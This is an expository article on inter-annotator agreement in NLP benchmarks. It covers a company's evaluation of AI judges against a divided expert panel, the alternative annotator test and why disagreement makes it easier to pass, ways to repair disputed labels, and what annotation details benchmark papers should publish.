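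Researchers who treat human agreement as a fixed ceiling on scores may replace a benchmark too early. Richie and colleagues describe a team that collected a new dataset of word similarity partly because systems had reached human agreement on the older ones, which might still have been useful. In their simulations, however, the model fell below human agreement when the annotators relied heavily on a feature missing from its input. If a system exceeds human agreement on items with no determinate answer, it has only become good at predicting the most popular answer.

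### A panel too divided to approve a judge

In the Redpine evaluation, for example, AI judges agreed with experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Redpine was testing its own search product, in October 2026, so it had an interest in the result. An AI model answered 179 biomedical questions twice, once with web search alone and once with both web search and Redpine's product. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer stated, contradicted or did not address each claim that a good answer needed. Three experts then labelled a sample of the same answers without knowing which search tools the model had used.

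Before the experts began, Redpine's researchers set minimum alphas of 0.80 for whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 for the three-way label. The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49. The researchers had made meeting these minimums a condition for calling an AI judge adequate, so *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* reports how closely Sonnet 5 and a second AI judge matched the experts but draws no conclusion about adequacy. A company could easily have advertised those results as proof that its judges were as good as the experts.

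The expert labels also left the size of the product's benefit uncertain. By the judge's labels, the product raised the share of required claims stated in the answers by 10.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.8 to 14.2. After correction with the expert labels, the estimate was 15.5 points, but the interval ran from −1.9 to 33.0. The interval widened mainly because the experts had labelled only two of the 88 questions on which the judge's labels showed no difference, rather than because the experts disagreed with each other.

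Both judges also passed a formal test of whether an AI model can replace a human annotator, beating all three experts. The researchers did not count this as evidence that the judges were adequate either, because the test gets easier to pass as the experts disagree more.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed this test for tasks without trusted gold labels. It works as follows:

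1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, check whether the model or that annotator is closer to the remaining annotators' labels. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share of wins is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

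A simple model shows why disagreement makes the test easier. Suppose three experts label yes/no items with balanced labels, each expert is right at rate r, the model is right at rate s, and all errors are independent. The expert's share of wins then exceeds the model's by an average of

(r − s)(2r − 1)

The first factor is the real difference in accuracy. The second measures how informative the other two experts are, and it falls to zero as their accuracy approaches chance. Given enough items, the model passes if the product of the two factors is smaller than ε.

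| Each expert is right | Kappa between experts | Accuracy the model needs, ε = 0.2 | Accuracy the model needs, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.81 | 73% | 84% |
| 85% | 0.49 | 56% | 71% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 20% | 45% |

With the weakest panel, a model that picked labels by coin toss would pass at either allowance. The middle row is closest to Redpine's panel, although Redpine's labels were not balanced. Redpine's judges probably did not need so much leniency, since they agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other.

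Calderon and colleagues also point out an opposite effect, in which inconsistent annotators make the comparison noisier, so a model that is good enough may fail the test when there are few items. They therefore recommend reporting the annotators' agreement and, when it is low, using more items and an allowance of 0.1 or less.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that works even when different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether alpha falls by more than a tenth of the human disagreement, 1 − α. The largest acceptable fall is therefore 0.02 when human alpha is 0.80 and 0.08 when it is 0.20.

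On CIFAR-10H, a set of images with independent gold labels, the new test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. In simulations, however, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. That minimum is far below Krippendorff's thresholds because it serves a different purpose. A model that passes at 0.2 may be a fair substitute for one of the annotators, but neither its labels nor theirs would be reliable enough to serve as gold.

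### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The gold label is wrong | Correct it | Expert time, and old scores that no longer compare with new ones |
| The guidelines leave a boundary open | Tighten the definition and re-annotate with new people | A new round of labelling, and perhaps a narrower construct |
| Several labels fit the item | Accept any of them | Items that are easier to guess |
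| People reasonably differ | Store how their labels split | Ten or more annotators per item |
| The item cannot support one answer | Drop it | A bias towards easy items |
| The cause is unknown, or the money has run out | Narrow the claim | A benchmark that answers a smaller question |

**Correcting labels** helps only where the guidelines determine an answer. If a team adjudicates the 200 indeterminate items again, it will replace one set of arbitrary labels with another, and a flawless system will still score about 90%. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, suggest asking whether an ambiguous item's label makes sense at all, which is often easier than choosing the best one. They also recommend checking a sample of the finished dataset and publishing the error rate. The sample has to be fairly large, because if reviewers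 find five errors in 100 random items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

Tightening a definition requires new annotators because the old ones know things that the guidelines leave out. Klie and colleagues warn that experts and project managers who run a pilot may rely on this unwritten knowledge. The new annotators should also relabel some items that nobody had disputed, because a changed definition can change those answers too. This is expensive. One research team spent about €6,300 of staff time labelling and adjudicating 72 descriptions of annotation work, each with up to 26 questions. The new definition may also fail, because disagreement can move to another boundary, as it did when the procurement experts split their criterion about reputation.

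Accepting several labels is fair to a system that picks a defensible answer, and it raises the flawless system's score to 100%. It works best when there are many possible labels. Accepting both answers to a yes/no item gives every system the point, so the 200 items would add 20 points to every score without helping to distinguish between systems. For such items, it is better to add a label such as "either answer is defensible" and test whether systems use it correctly.

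A benchmark can store the split among annotators, often called a soft label, instead of choosing one label. If 60% of annotators say "harmful" and a system gives that label a probability of 90%, the two differ by 0.3, so the system can score 0.7 for similarity. Penquitt and colleagues scored object detectors in roughly this way. A detector's ordinary accuracy score had almost no correlation with how closely its probabilities matched the human split, so the soft labels measured something that accuracy did not.

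At least 11 annotators labelled each object, and another 11 labelled the ambiguous ones. Even 11 annotators give only a rough estimate of opinion in the wider population. If that opinion is split 60 to 40, the share in a panel of 11 has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Soft labels also preserve annotators' mistakes and biases. For kitchen objects in one dataset, showing annotators a suggested category raised its share of the labels by about 17 points, and a statistical correction removed only a little over half of that increase.

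### What is lost when everyone must agree

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman would keep hard items out of the test until a better theory settles them. Dropping an item is sensible if someone has shown that two labels are defensible, but dropping every item on which annotators disagree is much cruder, because it also removes difficult questions that have a right answer.

Suppose the 800 well-posed items consist of 600 easy ones and 200 difficult ones, and each of three annotators gets a difficult one right 80% of the time. If the team keeps only unanimous items, it will remove about 150 of the 200 indeterminate items, but also about 96 of the 200 difficult ones. A system that gets every easy item and half of the difficult ones right has an accuracy of 87.5% on all the well-posed items. It will score about 92.6% on the well-posed items that remain, because a smaller share of them are difficult.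 Measuring agreement on the retained items won't reveal this inflation, because they were selected for unanimity.

A team can limit the damage by having experts review the disputed items, removing only those with a documented ambiguity, and publishing the removed items separately. It can then report scores with and without the removed items. If two systems swap ranks between the two sets of scores, readers will know that their order depends on contested labels.

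**Narrowing the claim** needs no new labels. A benchmark builder might say that a score measures agreement with a particular panel instead of harmfulness in general, or decline to rank systems whose scores are less than two points apart. Redpine narrowed its claim by not calling its judges adequate. Narrowing the claim is honest, but a benchmark's users may repeat the score without the qualification.

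### How papers report agreement

Readers need to know how the labels were made to choose a repair, but papers often leave this out. Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or checking. They judged that most of the publications they annotated managed quality well, but that the effort in 30% was below standard. Papers frequently gave an agreement value without interpreting it, and their samples were often too small for sound conclusions about agreement or error rates. Most teams adjudicated by majority vote, and probabilistic methods like Dawid and Skene's were reported for only three datasets. Few papers mentioned pilot studies or training.

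*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger audit of 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025.

| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the team recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
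| Annotator training | 18.7% |

Papers also often left out agreement values and the method of adjudication, especially when people were evaluating a model's output rather than building a dataset. This is unfortunate because such evaluations often support a paper's main claim. Reporting improved until about 2021 and more slowly after that, even though a major group of conferences introduced a checklist in 2022.

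The percentages are approximate. An AI model extracted the details, and its alpha with the adjudicated human labels was 0.61, slightly higher than the 0.59 between human annotators but below Krippendorff's lower threshold. One of the harder questions for the human annotators was whether guidelines were available. Kunilovskaya and colleagues chose papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation, so reporting in other papers may be worse.

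### The minimum a benchmark should publish

The individual labels are the most useful thing to publish, because other researchers can then calculate any agreement statistic themselves. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend describing the annotators and the procedure separately for every annotation task. They also advise against collecting sensitive personal details that have no bearing on the judgments. Together with the problems above, this suggests the following minimum:

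- the guidelines exactly as the annotators saw them, with the date of any change
- who the annotators were, how the team trained them, and whether they had helped to build the benchmark
- how the team chose the items for the agreement study, and how many there were
- every annotator's label from before any discussion or adjudication, under an anonymous identifier
- agreement for each question and each important label, with the coefficient, distance function, confidence interval and label frequencies
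- how often experts who had not seen the gold labels matched them on a random sample, and how often they matched each other
- how many items needed adjudication, who settled them and for what reason
- which items the team dropped or marked as having several defensible labels
- the score that a flawless system would be expected to get, and the smallest gap between two systems that the labels can support
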